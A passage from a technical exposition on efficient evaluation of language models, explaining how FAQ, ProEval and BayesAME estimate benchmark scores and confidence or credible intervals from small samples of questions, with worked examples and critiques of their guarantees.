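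A plain random sample of 200 questions from the bank of 1,000 gave a standard error of 2.90 points. Factorized Active Querying (FAQ) is designed to give a narrower confidence interval from the same number of questions. It uses the results of reference models that evaluators have already run on the bank to help predict which questions a new model will pass. The evaluator then samples questions with uncertain predictions more often.

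### Predictions from reference models

The reference results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. Many entries can be missing. The evaluator fits a factor model to this table, which gives each reference model i a short list of numbers uᵢ and each question j a list vⱼ of the same length. In the experiments the lists had between 8 and 64 numbers. The predicted chance that model i answers question j correctly is

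σ(uᵢ · vⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The product uᵢ · vⱼ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. Roughly, vⱼ describes the skills question j requires and uᵢ describes how much of each skill model i has, although nobody labels the skills.

For a new model, the evaluator keeps the question lists and has to learn only the model's own list u. It starts at the average of the reference models' lists, and their covariance matrix S describes the initial uncertainty. After each answer, the evaluator updates both with an approximation to Bayes' rule. If the prediction for question j was pⱼ and the score was fⱼ, then

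S_new = S − pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) S vⱼ vⱼ′ S / [1 + pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) vⱼ′ S vⱼ],

u_new = u + (fⱼ − pⱼ) S_new vⱼ.

Suppose the lists have only one number each, with u = 1, S = 1 and vⱼ = 1. The predicted chance of success is 73%. If the model fails the question, S falls to 0.84 and u to 0.39, and the predicted chance for another question with v = 1 falls to 60%. For a question with v = 2, the chance falls from 88% to 69%.

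The factor model is in effect an emulator, and the distribution for u would give a credible interval for the bank score. Wu and colleagues don't use this interval, because it would be only as reliable as the factor model.

### Choosing the next question

At each round, the evaluator gives every question two scores. The first is √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)), which is largest when the prediction is 50% and close to zero when the factor model is nearly certain. The second estimates how much an answer to question j would reduce the uncertainty about u, counting only the uncertainty that affects the predicted bank score. The second score has more weight in early rounds, because good predictions help in all later rounds, and its weight then falls steadily to zero.

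The evaluator combines the scores into probabilities hⱼ that add up to 1, and picks question j with probability

πⱼ = τ/N + (1 − τ)hⱼ.

The τ/N term gives every question some chance of selection, even one whose answer looks certain. With the recommended τ = 0.05, every question's chance is at least 5% of its chance under uniform sampling.

The first score comes from treating each answer as a coin toss with a known probability of success, but a deterministic model's answers are fixed. For fixed answers and predictions, it would be best to pick each question with probability proportional to the size of its prediction error, |fⱼ − pⱼ|, which the evaluator can't know in advance. The evaluator therefore uses the coin-toss assumption to plan the selection, and the interval doesn't depend on it.

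### Why wrong predictions don't bias the estimate

Averaging the predictions over the whole bank would give a biased estimate if the factor model is wrong. Averaging the scores of the selected questions would also be biased, because the evaluator selects some questions more often than others. FAQ combines the two. If round t selects question j, that round's estimate is

φₜ = average prediction over the whole bank + (fⱼ − pⱼ) / (Nπⱼ).

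The last term is an inverse-probability correction. It divides the prediction error by the question's selection probability, so a question that the evaluator rarely picks gets more weight when picked. The final estimate is the average of φₜ over all n rounds.

Take a bank of four questions on which the model's bank score is 50%. The evaluator picks the third question twice as often as the others because its prediction is the closest to 50%:

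| Question | Prediction | Actual score | Selection probability | Correction | Estimate φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.125 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.000 | −0.350 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.250 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.375 | 0.275 |

The average prediction is 65%, which is 15 points too high. The expected score of a selected question is 0.2 + 0.4 = 60%, also too high. But the expected value of φ is

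0.2 × 0.775 − 0.2 × 0.350 + 0.4 × 0.900 + 0.2 × 0.275 = 0.50,

which is exactly the bank score. This always happens, because the selection probability cancels. Question j comes up with probability πⱼ and contributes (fⱼ − pⱼ)/(Nπⱼ), so the expected correction is the average of fⱼ − pⱼ over the bank. Adding it to the average prediction leaves the average of fⱼ. The argument holds in every round, whatever the earlier answers did to the predictions and selection probabilities, so the average over the rounds is unbiased too.

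Bad predictions make the estimate noisier. In this example, a single round's φ has a standard deviation of 48 points, only slightly below the 50 points from picking one question with equal probabilities and using its score. If the prediction for question 2 were 0.2 instead of 0.8, the standard deviation would fall to 26 points, and the evaluator would need about a quarter as many rounds as with equal-probability selection for the same precision.

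### The theorem and its conditions

The estimate is unbiased for any number of rounds, but a confidence interval also depends on how the estimate's error is distributed. Wu and colleagues prove that, as n grows with n no larger than N, the error divided by its estimated standard error approaches a standard normal distribution. The 95% interval is therefore the estimate plus or minus 1.96σ̂/√n, where the evaluator calculates σ̂² from the observed prediction errors and their selection probabilities.

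The proof uses a central limit theorem for martingale differences, which are errors that average zero given everything that happened before. It needs three conditions:

- The variance of φₜ, averaged over the rounds, settles down to a positive constant.
- No small number of rounds dominates the total error.
- The predictions, divided by their selection probabilities, don't vary too much.

The τ/N term guarantees the last two because it keeps each correction below 1/τ = 20 in size. The first is plausible if the predictions stabilize as answers come in.

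Wu and colleagues call the coverage "model-free" because none of the conditions requires the factor model to be correct. The coverage of a 95% Gaussian process interval, by contrast, depends on the kernel.

### Repeated questions and the full run

FAQ selects with replacement, so the same question can come up again, which wastes a run if the model is deterministic. Setting the selection probability of each used question to zero and rescaling the rest would prevent repeats, but it breaks the cancellation if the estimator keeps the original probabilities. In the four-question bank, suppose question 3 has come up and the predictions haven't changed. The other three questions would now each have a one-in-three chance of selection, while the corrections would still assume one in five. The expected value of φ would be 23% instead of 50%. On MMLU-Pro, Wu and colleagues found that this shortcut gave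 poor coverage at moderate and large budgets, with little gain in accuracy.

Because the evaluator draws questions with replacement, the interval also need not shrink to zero as the number of draws approaches the size of the bank. If an evaluator makes 1,000 equal-probability draws from a bank of 1,000, about 37% of the questions never come up. The estimator also keeps using predictions for questions whose answers the evaluator already knows.

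In the follow-up paper, *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu and colleagues developed a version that samples questions without replacement. It uses known answers instead of their predictions and applies the correction only to the remaining questions. It was consistently more efficient than the original on both of the paper's language-model test suites.

This version doesn't reach zero at a full run either, because it still averages the estimates from all rounds equally, including the noisy early ones. For a model with a bank score of 70%, equal selection probabilities and the same prediction for every question, the standard errors for the bank score are:

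| Draws from a bank of 1,000 | FAQ, with replacement | Follow-up, without replacement | Plain average, without replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 3.24 points | 2.92 points | 2.90 points |
| 800 | 1.62 points | 1.04 points | 0.72 points |
| 1,000 | 1.45 points | 0.84 points | 0 |

Good predictions would lower the values in the first two columns, but an evaluator who has run the whole bank should report the average. The follow-up's theorem excludes runs that cover nearly the whole bank. The methods are for evaluators who can run only a small part of it.

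The 1.45 points in the last row come from drawing with replacement. They happen to equal this bank's question-sampling error, which an interval for the population score would also have to include.

If the model isn't deterministic, repeating a question is less wasteful because each run is a new sample of the model's behavior. If the runs are independent, the same cancellation makes FAQ's estimate unbiased for the model's average chance of success across the questions.

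### Tests on recorded results

Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on recorded results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The data cover more than 4,400 models and 21,500 questions, split between MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions) and a suite combining five benchmarks (9,574). The older half of the models served as reference models and the newer half as test models. Each question has one recorded answer per model, so the answers were fixed, as the method assumes, and each model's true score on the full bank was known.

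The experiments used ten question budgets, from 2.5% to 25% of the bank, and repeated the selection 100 times for each test model. With complete reference results, FAQ matched the interval width of uniform sampling with a fifth to a quarter as many questions. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions with FAQ gave intervals about as narrow as 7,500 with uniform sampling. Coverage stayed within one percentage point of 95%, even at the smallest budgets, and didn't vary systematically with a model's release date or accuracy.

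The fivefold saving is partly due to the weak form of uniform sampling used as the baseline. Each question was included independently with probability n/N, and the estimate divided the number of right answers by the planned n, even when the sample had more or fewer questions. For the model that scores 70% on a bank of 1,000, with 200 questions planned, the number of right answers has a standard deviation of √(700 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 10.6. The standard error is therefore 5.3 points, compared with 2.90 for the average of exactly 200 random questions.

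This form of uniform sampling has 1/(1 − B) times the variance of the plain average. A fivefold advantage over it would therefore be a threefold advantage over the plain average for a model that scores 40%, and only a 1.5-fold advantage for one that scores 70%. These conversions are rough because the reported fivefold figure is an average over models. FAQ was also 1.8 to 2.4 times as efficient as the best of the other methods tested, some of which used each question's average result among the reference models as a prediction. That comparison favored the other methods, because Wu and colleagues tuned them on the test models but tuned FAQ only on older models.

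The size of the gain depended on the predictions. At a budget of 7.5%, Wu and colleagues sorted the test models by how well the factor model predicted their answers before seeing any of them:

| Test models | Answers predicted correctly in advance | Efficiency relative to uniform sampling | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-predicted quarter | 66% | 2.6 times | 94.6% to 94.8% in all four quarters |
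| Best-predicted quarter | 80% | 5.4 times | 94.6% to 94.8% in all four quarters |

This is good evidence for the model-free claim, since worse predictions made the intervals wider but didn't reduce their coverage. Removing the newest half of the reference models had a similar effect. The advantage over uniform sampling fell to between 3.3 and 3.6 times at the three budgets tested, and coverage stayed within 0.6 points of 95%.

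FAQ needs a fair amount of earlier data. When only 0.1% of the reference results were available, it had a small advantage over the other methods at most budgets and none at the two largest. For a benchmark with no earlier results, Wu and colleagues borrowed question factors from MMLU-Pro questions with similar wording, which gave a gain of at most 1.32 times over uniform sampling. Tuning the method can also require extra runs on other models, which the budgets don't include.

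FAQ's advantage also shrank at larger budgets. Wu and colleagues compared it with an older method that uses the same predictions but goes through the bank in a fixed order, deciding at each question whether to ask it. FAQ gave narrower intervals at budgets below about 10% of the bank, but the older method's intervals eventually became narrower as the budget grew. Wu and colleagues suggest that this was partly due to repeated questions and to very uneven selection probabilities, which inflate the corrections.

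### When the sample is too small for the theorem

The coverage guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't establish how many questions are enough. The follow-up paper includes a case where several thousand were too few. The task was to estimate what share of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent, and only 223 were. With 2.5% of the transactions checked, the 95% intervals contained the true share only 64.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for uniform sampling.

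Wu and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the rarity of fraud, made worse by confident mistakes in the predictions. The initial prediction model gave 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so the evaluator seldom selected them. If a sample misses all of them, both the estimate and its standard error are too small, because the sample lacks the large corrections those frauds would have produced. The same could happen on a safety benchmark where a model fails only a few questions, all of which the reference models passed.

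The predictions can also increase the variance. In the follow-up's tests on seven other datasets, the new version beat uniform sampling on five, including both language-model suites, but did worse on an HIV drug-screening dataset and a survey about online scams. On those two, updating the predictions after the first answer made them worse on average. A related estimator, *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), multiplies the prediction-based adjustment by a coefficient that the evaluator can lower or set to zero. It did better than the follow-up method on those two datasets but worse on the language-model suites at most budgets.

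A bound that holds at every sample size would avoid the normal approximation, but the standard one is useless here. With τ = 0.05, a single correction can be as large as 20, on a scale where the bank score lies between 0 and 1. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which uses only this limit, gives a 95% interval with a half-width of

20 × √(2 ln 40 / 1,200) = 1.57

after 1,200 questions. In percentage points, that is plus or minus 157. The corresponding bound for the plain average of 1,200 questions picked with equal probability is plus or minus 3.9 points.

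Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, obtain usable finite-sample intervals from the same predictions and corrections. They also address another restriction of FAQ, which is that its interval is valid only if the evaluator fixes the number of questions in advance instead of stopping when the interval looks narrow enough.

One of their methods tests every possible bank score m with an imaginary bet. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied each round by 1 + λ(φₜ − m). The bet size λ is chosen before the answer is seen and is small enough that the stake can't become negative. If m is the true score, φₜ − m averages zero, so the bettor can't expect to gain, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The interval consists of the values of m whose stakes are still below 20, and it is valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

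If some questions have very small selection probabilities, φₜ can take extreme values, so the bets have to be small and the interval shrinks slowly. In Hsu and Shekhar's simulations, no selection rule was best for every kind of question bank, and the betting method with equal selection probabilities was always competitive.

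## A Gaussian process over benchmark questions: ProEval

FAQ's intervals stay valid even when its predictions are wrong, because the evaluator draws the questions at random. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind researchers in April 2026, places a Gaussian process over a benchmark's questions and estimates a model's score from about 1% of them, without drawing them at random. The uncertainty comes from the prior, as it does with an emulator for a car crash simulator, so ProEval is the closest transfer of the simulator approach to benchmark scores. ProEval also searches for questions that a model is likely to fail, but the score estimates don't depend on that search.

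### Bayesian quadrature

Quadrature means calculating an integral or average numerically. Bayesian quadrature treats the average as an unknown quantity to infer from a few values of the function. According to Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026), in *Bayesian Quadrature*, Persi Diaconis and Anthony O'Hagan popularized the idea from the late 1980s. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) breaks it into four steps, which for a benchmark are:

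1. place a prior on the function f that gives the model's score on each question,
2. run the model on some of the questions,
3. update the prior with Bayes' rule,
4. average the updated function over the whole bank.

The third step uses the same formulas that predict a simulator's output at a single new input. They give every question j an updated mean m(j) and every pair of questions an updated covariance k(i, j). The bank score then has

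mean = (1/N) Σⱼ m(j),

variance = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(i, j).

The double sum includes each question's own variance, k(j, j), and the covariance of every pair. The emulator's errors on different questions mostly cancel in the average if they are unrelated, but not if they are positively correlated.

Take a bank of three questions, A, B and C, with 1 for a right answer. Before any runs, each has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.24. A and B are similar, with a covariance of 0.18, and C is unrelated to both. The bank score has a mean of 60% and a variance of

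(3 × 0.24 + 2 × 0.18) / 9 = 0.12,

which is a standard deviation of 34.6 points.

The evaluator runs question A, and the model gets it right. The mean for B rises to 0.6 + (0.18/0.24) × 0.4 = 0.9, and its variance falls to 0.24 − 0.18²/0.24 = 0.105. Nothing changes for C. The new estimate is (1 + 0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 83.3%, with a variance of (0 + 0.105 + 0.24)/9 = 0.0383 and a standard deviation of 19.6 points. If the model had failed A, the estimate would have been 25%, with the same standard deviation.

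A 95% credible interval around 83.3% runs from 45% to 122%. The bank score can only be 33%, 67% or 100%, so a normal distribution fits badly here. The impossible values matter less in a large bank, where the average can take many values and its standard deviation is smaller.

The formula for the mean includes the observed scores, but the formula for the variance does not. If the model passes A but fails B, despite the strong correlation between them, the interval is exactly as wide as if the model had passed both. Only a change to the kernel would widen it, and 15 answers provide little information for re-estimating a kernel. Mahsereci and Karvonen call this kind of uncertainty "wholly distinct in character" from the sample variance of a random sample, which is computed from the observed values. They add that some mismatch between the prior and the real function is inevitable outside toy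 examples.

### Two kernels for questions

An engineer can measure the distance between two temperatures. For questions, Huang and colleagues need another source of covariances, and they use two.

The first is a table of past results. With R reference models, let y(i, j) be the score of reference model i on question j, and ȳ(j) the average for that question. The prior mean is ȳ(j), and the prior covariance between questions j and l is the ordinary sample covariance:

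k(j, l) = Σᵢ [y(i, j) − ȳ(j)] [y(i, l) − ȳ(l)] / (R − 1).

Two questions have a high covariance if the same reference models tend to pass both. This kernel doesn't need a measure of distance between texts, but it works only for questions the reference models have already answered.

It also makes strong assumptions when R is small. Suppose there are two reference models and no nugget, and the new model passes a question that the first reference model passed and the second failed. The formulas predict, with zero variance, that the new model will match the first on every question in the bank. In general, R − 1 suitable answers are enough to reduce the variance of the whole bank to zero. With 15 reference models, that is 14 answers for a bank of more than 1,500 questions.

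ProEval avoids this false certainty by adding a nugget, a noise variance σ² for each observed score. The nugget is useful even if the model is deterministic, because it allows for behavior that the reference models don't explain. But its size affects the interval's width. The quick-start example in Google DeepMind's *ProEval* code repository sets σ² to 0.3, although the variance of a score that is either 0 or 1 can't exceed 0.25. In the three-question bank, a nugget of 0.3 would leave a standard deviation of 23 points even after the evaluator had run all three questions and so knew the bank score exactly.

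A nugget doesn't help with questions on which all the reference models got the same result. Such a question has zero variance and zero covariance with every other question, so the prediction for it never changes. If every reference model failed the same 10% of the bank and a new model solves half of those questions, the estimate will be 5 points too low, even if all the other predictions are perfect.

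The second kernel is a Matérn kernel, a standard choice in computer experiments, applied to embeddings of the questions' wording. The covariance between two questions falls as the distance between their embeddings grows. One version uses the embeddings as they are. The other adjusts them with a small neural network trained on past results, so that questions with similar results move closer together. Both can handle questions that no model has answered.

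However, text has no natural measure of distance, as physical inputs do. "Is 91 a prime number?" and "Is 97 a prime number?" have almost the same wording but different answers, and a model that says yes to both gets the first wrong. Distance between embeddings mostly reflects topic and phrasing, which may have little to do with difficulty. The choice of embedding model also matters. When Huang and colleagues tried four on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require multi-step reasoning, the error after 50 questions ranged from 4.3 to 9.0 points.

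### Choosing the questions in advance

At each step, ProEval runs the question that would reduce the variance of the bank score the most. For a candidate question q, the reduction is

c(q)² / [k(q, q) + σ²],

where c(q) is the average of k(q, j) over all questions j in the bank. A question is worth running if its result is informative about many others.

In the three-question bank without a nugget, c is (0.24 + 0.18)/3 = 0.14 for A and 0.24/3 = 0.08 for C. Running A reduces the variance by 0.14²/0.24 = 0.082, and running C reduces it by only 0.027, so A comes first. (B would do equally well.) After A, the best choice is C, because A has already provided most of the information about B:

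| Questions run | Standard deviation of the bank score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 34.6 points |
| A | 19.6 points |
| A and B | 16.3 points |
| A and C | 10.8 points |
| All three | 0 |

The rule uses only covariances, and a Gaussian process's covariance updates depend on which questions the evaluator has run, not on the model's scores. The evaluator can therefore choose all the questions before running the model and run them in parallel.

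The drawback is that ProEval, unlike FAQ, doesn't adjust its later choices of questions after a surprising answer, such as a model's failure on an easy question. Its selection rule also never favors questions on which the reference models all agree, so it is unlikely to detect that a new model behaves differently on them.

### Tests on 16 models

Huang and colleagues tested ProEval on nine benchmarks and 16 models, using recorded results so that they knew each bank score. The budget was 1% of each bank, or about 15 questions in most cases. The table gives absolute errors, in percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on five of the benchmarks. MMLU here means its professional law questions, SVAMP is a set of school mathematics problems, and DICES tests whether the model's safety ratings of conversations agree with those of human raters.

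| Benchmark | Questions in the bank | Random sampling | ProEval with past results | ProEval with raw embeddings, new benchmark and model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 1,534 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| StrategyQA | 1,603 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| SVAMP | 700 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| DICES | 1,500 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 26.0 |

When ProEval had past results to use, it beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks. The last column covers the hardest case, where ProEval has no earlier results for either the benchmark or the model. It then starts from a prior mean of 50% for every question and relies only on the questions' wording. It still beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks, but its error of 26 points on DICES is too large for most purposes.

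The figures for random sampling are averages over five random draws. ProEval's are single results, because it picks the same questions every time, and a single small error can be luck. The appendix has the same results for the other 15 models. Averaged over all 16, the errors in points are:

| Benchmark | Random sampling | Past results, random questions | Past results, chosen questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
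| MMLU | 9.3 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| StrategyQA | 7.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| DICES | 11.1 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K | 4.7 | 6.9 | 4.8 |

On MMLU, the improvement for Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from tenfold to twofold, which is still useful because random sampling would need about four times as many questions to halve its error. On StrategyQA and DICES, most of the improvement came from the past results, and choosing the questions carefully added little. On GSM8K, ProEval was no better than random sampling on average because of one very bad result for Gemma 3 12B.

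Huang and colleagues also report that ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer questions than the other methods to come within one point of the bank score, and that it often needed only one or two questions. One or two answers can't contain much information about a bank of 1,500 questions, so in those cases the average of the reference models must already have been close to the bank score. The evaluator couldn't have known when the estimate was within one point, because checking requires the bank score.

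### Unsuitable reference models

Using past results from reference models can make an estimate less accurate than ignoring them, an effect called negative transfer. On GSM8K, ProEval's error for Gemma 3 12B was 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 11.6 points, compared with 7.6. Both models are weaker than most of the others studied, so they fail many questions that the reference models pass. In another test on GSM8K, Huang and colleagues used only two reference models at a time, and the worst pairs gave errors up to 100 times as large as those from the best pairs.

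ProEval addresses this problem by choosing the reference models according to how they behave on other benchmarks. It reduces each model's question-by-question results to a few numbers, sorts the models into clusters, and uses only the models in the new model's cluster. If the cluster has fewer than three models, ProEval gives no estimate. In one clustering, based on SVAMP, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell outside the main group.

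It is unclear how much this procedure helps. Across 78 combinations of model and benchmark, clustering alone gave a mean error of 3.9 points. Withholding an estimate in the 17 cases with small clusters reduced the mean error to 2.7 points for the rest. But using every other model as a reference, without clustering or withholding estimates, gave a mean error of 2.8 points over all 78. Clustering had a slightly lower median error, 1.1 points compared with 1.3. Clustering also requires the new model's results on other benchmarks, so it can't be used for a model's first evaluation.

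An independent study found that the problem is especially serious for models that are better than all the reference models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 ways of estimating a bank score from 50 questions on 19 benchmarks. In one test, they picked the reference models at random. In the other, the reference models were the worst half of the models and the test models were the best 30%. The average errors for four of the methods, in points, were:

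| Method | Reference models picked at random | Test models better than all reference models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on the results of a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Filling in the table from a few common patterns | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Predictions corrected with a random sample | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Even with 200 questions, the regression's error for the better models was still 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for a plain random sample. The method in the last row, which corrects its predictions in much the same way as FAQ does, beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even for the better models, but by 200 questions it had almost no advantage.

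The study didn't include ProEval, but the third method in the table resembles ProEval's first kernel. Both assume that a new model's results are a mixture of patterns already present in the reference results. ProEval's own tests were easier in this respect because the possible reference models for Gemini 2.5 Flash included stronger ones, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. A company evaluating a new frontier model wouldn't have results from anything stronger.

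### What the theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove that ProEval's estimate is "unbiased and bounded". In both parts of the proof, they assume that the scores of the reference models and the new model are draws from one Gaussian process, with normally distributed noise. They also compare ProEval's estimate with the estimate from the true prior, not with the bank score.

"Unbiased" means that if the evaluator repeatedly collected new sets of reference models from the same process, the estimates would on average equal the one from the true prior. The estimate from the true prior can still be wrong for a particular model. In the three-question bank, a model that passes A and B but fails C has a bank score of 66.7%. The evaluator always starts with A, so even with the true prior, the estimate after that question is always 83.3%. FAQ's estimate, by contrast, is unbiased for the bank score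 itself.

The bound limits how far the estimate can be from the one with the true prior. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most

√( 4N [n + 1 + 2√(nL) + 2L − 2/R] / [(R − n − 2)δ] ) × √(κ + σ²), where L = ln(4N/δ).

Here n is the number of questions run and κ is the largest prior variance of any question. The formula requires more than n + 2 reference models. In the tests n was about 15 and there were at most 15 reference models, so the number under the first square root is negative and the bound doesn't exist.

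Huang and colleagues say the bound is useful only if the number of reference models grows faster than the number of questions. They suggest that a company could have more models than questions during development, when it evaluates many versions of the same model. But having more models than questions wouldn't be enough at realistic sizes. For the 1,534 MMLU questions, with 15 answers, δ = 0.05 and κ + σ² = 0.25, the bound falls below 100 percentage points only with about two million reference models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and rely on the tests to show that the estimates are accurate.

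The assumption of normal noise is also false for scores of 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues say they made this trade-off deliberately to get exact formulas. Mahsereci and Karvonen confirm that non-Gaussian versions have no general formula and need approximations. When Huang and colleagues tried a Gaussian process designed for two-valued outcomes, the error rose from 1.1 to 16.5 points on StrategyQA and from 0.5 to 5.2 on SVAMP. They consider this too little evidence to judge the alternative. For an average over 1,500 questions, getting the shape of the distribution wrong probably matters less than getting the covariances wrong, because errors shared by many questions don't cancel.

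### No test of the intervals

ProEval computes a variance for the bank score, so an evaluator could report a 95% credible interval. Nobody has shown that such intervals would contain the bank score 95% of the time. Huang and colleagues measure only how far the estimates are from the bank scores, in both the main text and the appendices. An estimate can be accurate while its stated uncertainty is far too small or too large. The coverage failures of simulator emulators are a good reason to check ProEval's intervals.

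The existing data would allow a first check of ProEval's intervals without rerunning any model. The study covers 140 combinations of model and benchmark with known bank scores, and ProEval already calculates a variance for each. Counting how many of the 140 intervals based on these variances contain the bank score would show whether the intervals are roughly right for models like these. This would be weaker evidence than 140 independent trials, because many of the models come from the same few companies and make similar mistakes. The result might also not hold for a new model that is stronger than its reference models.

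Until someone does this, ProEval's variance is best used for choosing questions. That choice depends only on how the questions rank. Multiplying every covariance and the nugget by the same number would change the width of the interval but not the ranking.

### The bank score as the target

Huang and colleagues define their target as a population score, the average over a distribution of inputs. In their experiments, however, they measure errors against the average over the questions in the bank. The reported accuracy therefore applies to the bank score and covers only the approximation error.

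Suppose an emulator predicted every result in the 1,000-question bank perfectly after 10 runs. The evaluator would know that the bank score is 70%, but the standard error for the population score would still be 1.45 points. If the emulator had an approximation error of 1 point, independent of the question-sampling error, the combined error would be √(1² + 1.45²) = 1.76 points. Reducing the approximation error below 1 point makes little difference to the precision of the population estimate.

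Some of ProEval's banks are samples from larger collections. The bank for Jigsaw, a benchmark of toxic online comments, has 1,500 of the 150,000 comments. If those were a random sample and a model scored 70% on them, that score would estimate the score on the full collection with a standard error of about 1.2 points. An estimate within one point of the score on the 1,500 comments could therefore be more than one point away from the score on all 150,000.

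The kernel based on past results can't extend the estimate to questions outside the bank, because it has no covariances for them. The text kernel could in principle, because any question can be embedded. An evaluator could collect a large set of unanswered questions from the population, such as real user requests, and average the Gaussian process over those instead of the bank. The interval would then describe a population that the evaluator had defined and sampled. But it would depend entirely on the text kernel, which was the less accurate of the two for Gemini 2.5 Flash on most of the benchmarks.

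## Deciding when enough questions have been run: BayesAME

ProEval's user has to decide in advance how many questions to run, and can't tell afterwards whether that was enough. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, July 2026) lets the evaluator specify a precision instead, and runs questions until its credible interval for the bank score is that narrow. Like ProEval, it uses Bayesian quadrature with reference models. If the interval understates the uncertainty, the evaluation stops too early.

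### Grouping questions by their past results

Two questions belong to the same group if each reference model got the same result on both. With three reference models, for example, all the questions that the first two passed and the third failed form one group. The new model has an unknown ability on each group, roughly its chance of passing a question in that group.

The abilities have a joint normal prior. A group's prior mean is the share of reference models that passed its questions. For right-or-wrong scores, the prior covariance between groups b and c is

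α exp(−βd),

where d is the share of reference models that passed one group and failed the other. The program re-estimates α and β from the new model's answers after every 50 questions.

Unlike ProEval, BayesAME gives every question a positive variance, α, including those on which all the reference models agree. If a new model solves a question that every reference model failed, the predictions for the other questions they all failed go up.

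A single score equals the ability plus noise with variance σ²N_b, where N_b is the number of questions in the group. Let m_b be the number of those questions that the evaluator has not yet run, and k(b, c) the updated covariance between two abilities. The variance of the bank score is then

(1/N²) × [ Σ_b m_b σ²N_b + Σ_b Σ_c m_b m_c k(b, c) ].

Only questions not yet run contribute to it.

In a small example, a bank has five questions and there are five reference models. Four of the models passed the three questions in group A, and two passed the two questions in group B, so the prior means are 0.8 and 0.4. If each ability has a variance of 0.10, the covariance is 0.05, and σ² is 0.05, the noise variance of a single score is 0.15 in group A and 0.10 in group B. Before any runs, the estimated bank score is (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4)/5 = 64%.

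The evaluator runs one question from A, and the model gets it right. The score was 0.2 above its prediction and had a total variance of 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. The ability on A therefore rises to 0.8 + (0.10/0.25) × 0.2 = 0.88, and the ability on B to 0.4 + (0.05/0.25) × 0.2 = 0.44. The new estimate is (1 + 2 × 0.88 + 2 × 0.44)/5 = 72.8%. The standard deviation falls as the evaluator continues:

| Questions run | Standard deviation of the bank score |
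| --- | --- |
| None | 31.9 points |
| One from A | 23.2 points |
| All three from A | 14.6 points |
| All three from A, one from B | 7.6 points |
| All five | 0 |

After all three questions from A have been run, the ability on A still has a standard deviation of 18 points, but this no longer matters directly because no questions from A remain.

### What the noise stands for

For a deterministic model, the noise represents differences between questions that the reference models' results don't show, not variation between reruns. Two questions can have the same result for every reference model but different results for the new one, perhaps because only one of them contains a trap that the new model falls into. Once the model has answered a question, its score counts exactly, which is why the last row of the table is zero. ProEval averages the abilities instead of the scores, so its nugget leaves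 some uncertainty even after a full run.

The size of the noise is harder to justify. Cordero Encinar and colleagues multiply σ² by the group's size so that the average over a whole group has the same noise variance whatever its size. They fix σ² at 0.1 for banks with shared patterns and at 0.0001 for banks where almost every question has its own pattern.

Suppose 100 questions in a bank of 1,000 form one group, and the other 900 all have different patterns. With σ² = 0.1, BayesAME assigns each score in the large group a noise variance of 10, although a score of 0 or 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. Even if the evaluator knew every ability exactly, the method's 95% interval would be wider than 3 points until about 950 questions had run. For a model that scores 70%, the plain average of a random sample narrows its interval to 3 points after about 780 questions, so BayesAME would stop much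 too late in a bank like this.

With σ² = 0.0001, the intervals could instead be too narrow, because the Gaussian process passes almost exactly through every score. Simulator emulators that did this without a nugget often had that problem.

### The return to random selection

BayesAME picks questions at random if the number of groups is more than ten below the number of questions. Otherwise, almost every question has its own pattern, and BayesAME runs the question expected to reduce the variance of the bank score the most.

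The method can't distinguish between questions within a group. Cordero Encinar and colleagues found that choosing questions by their expected information biased the estimate when one group was much larger than the rest, whereas random selection runs questions from each group roughly in proportion to its size.

Shared patterns are common with right-or-wrong scores. Nine reference models can produce only 2⁹ = 512 patterns, fewer than the 1,192 questions in a common version of the science benchmark GPQA. Adding models doesn't always fix this, because some questions are so easy or so hard that nearly all models get the same result. Even with roughly 60 to 140 reference models, three of the six right-or-wrong benchmarks tested still had too many shared patterns.

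When BayesAME selects questions at random, it also changes its estimate. It adds the average prediction error on the questions already run to the average prediction over the whole bank, much as FAQ does when all selection probabilities are equal. In the five-question example, after one right answer from A, this gives 70.4% + 12% = 82.4%, compared with 72.8% without this change. The correction limits the error from bad predictions in a large group, but it isn't exactly unbiased, because the predictions use the same answers.

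The credible interval remains centered on the original estimate of 72.8%. Cordero Encinar and colleagues keep the interval separate from the 82.4% figure so that it describes the bank score rather than a particular estimator. Centering the interval on 82.4% would ignore the 9.6-point gap between the two figures.

### When to stop

The evaluation ends once both of these conditions hold:

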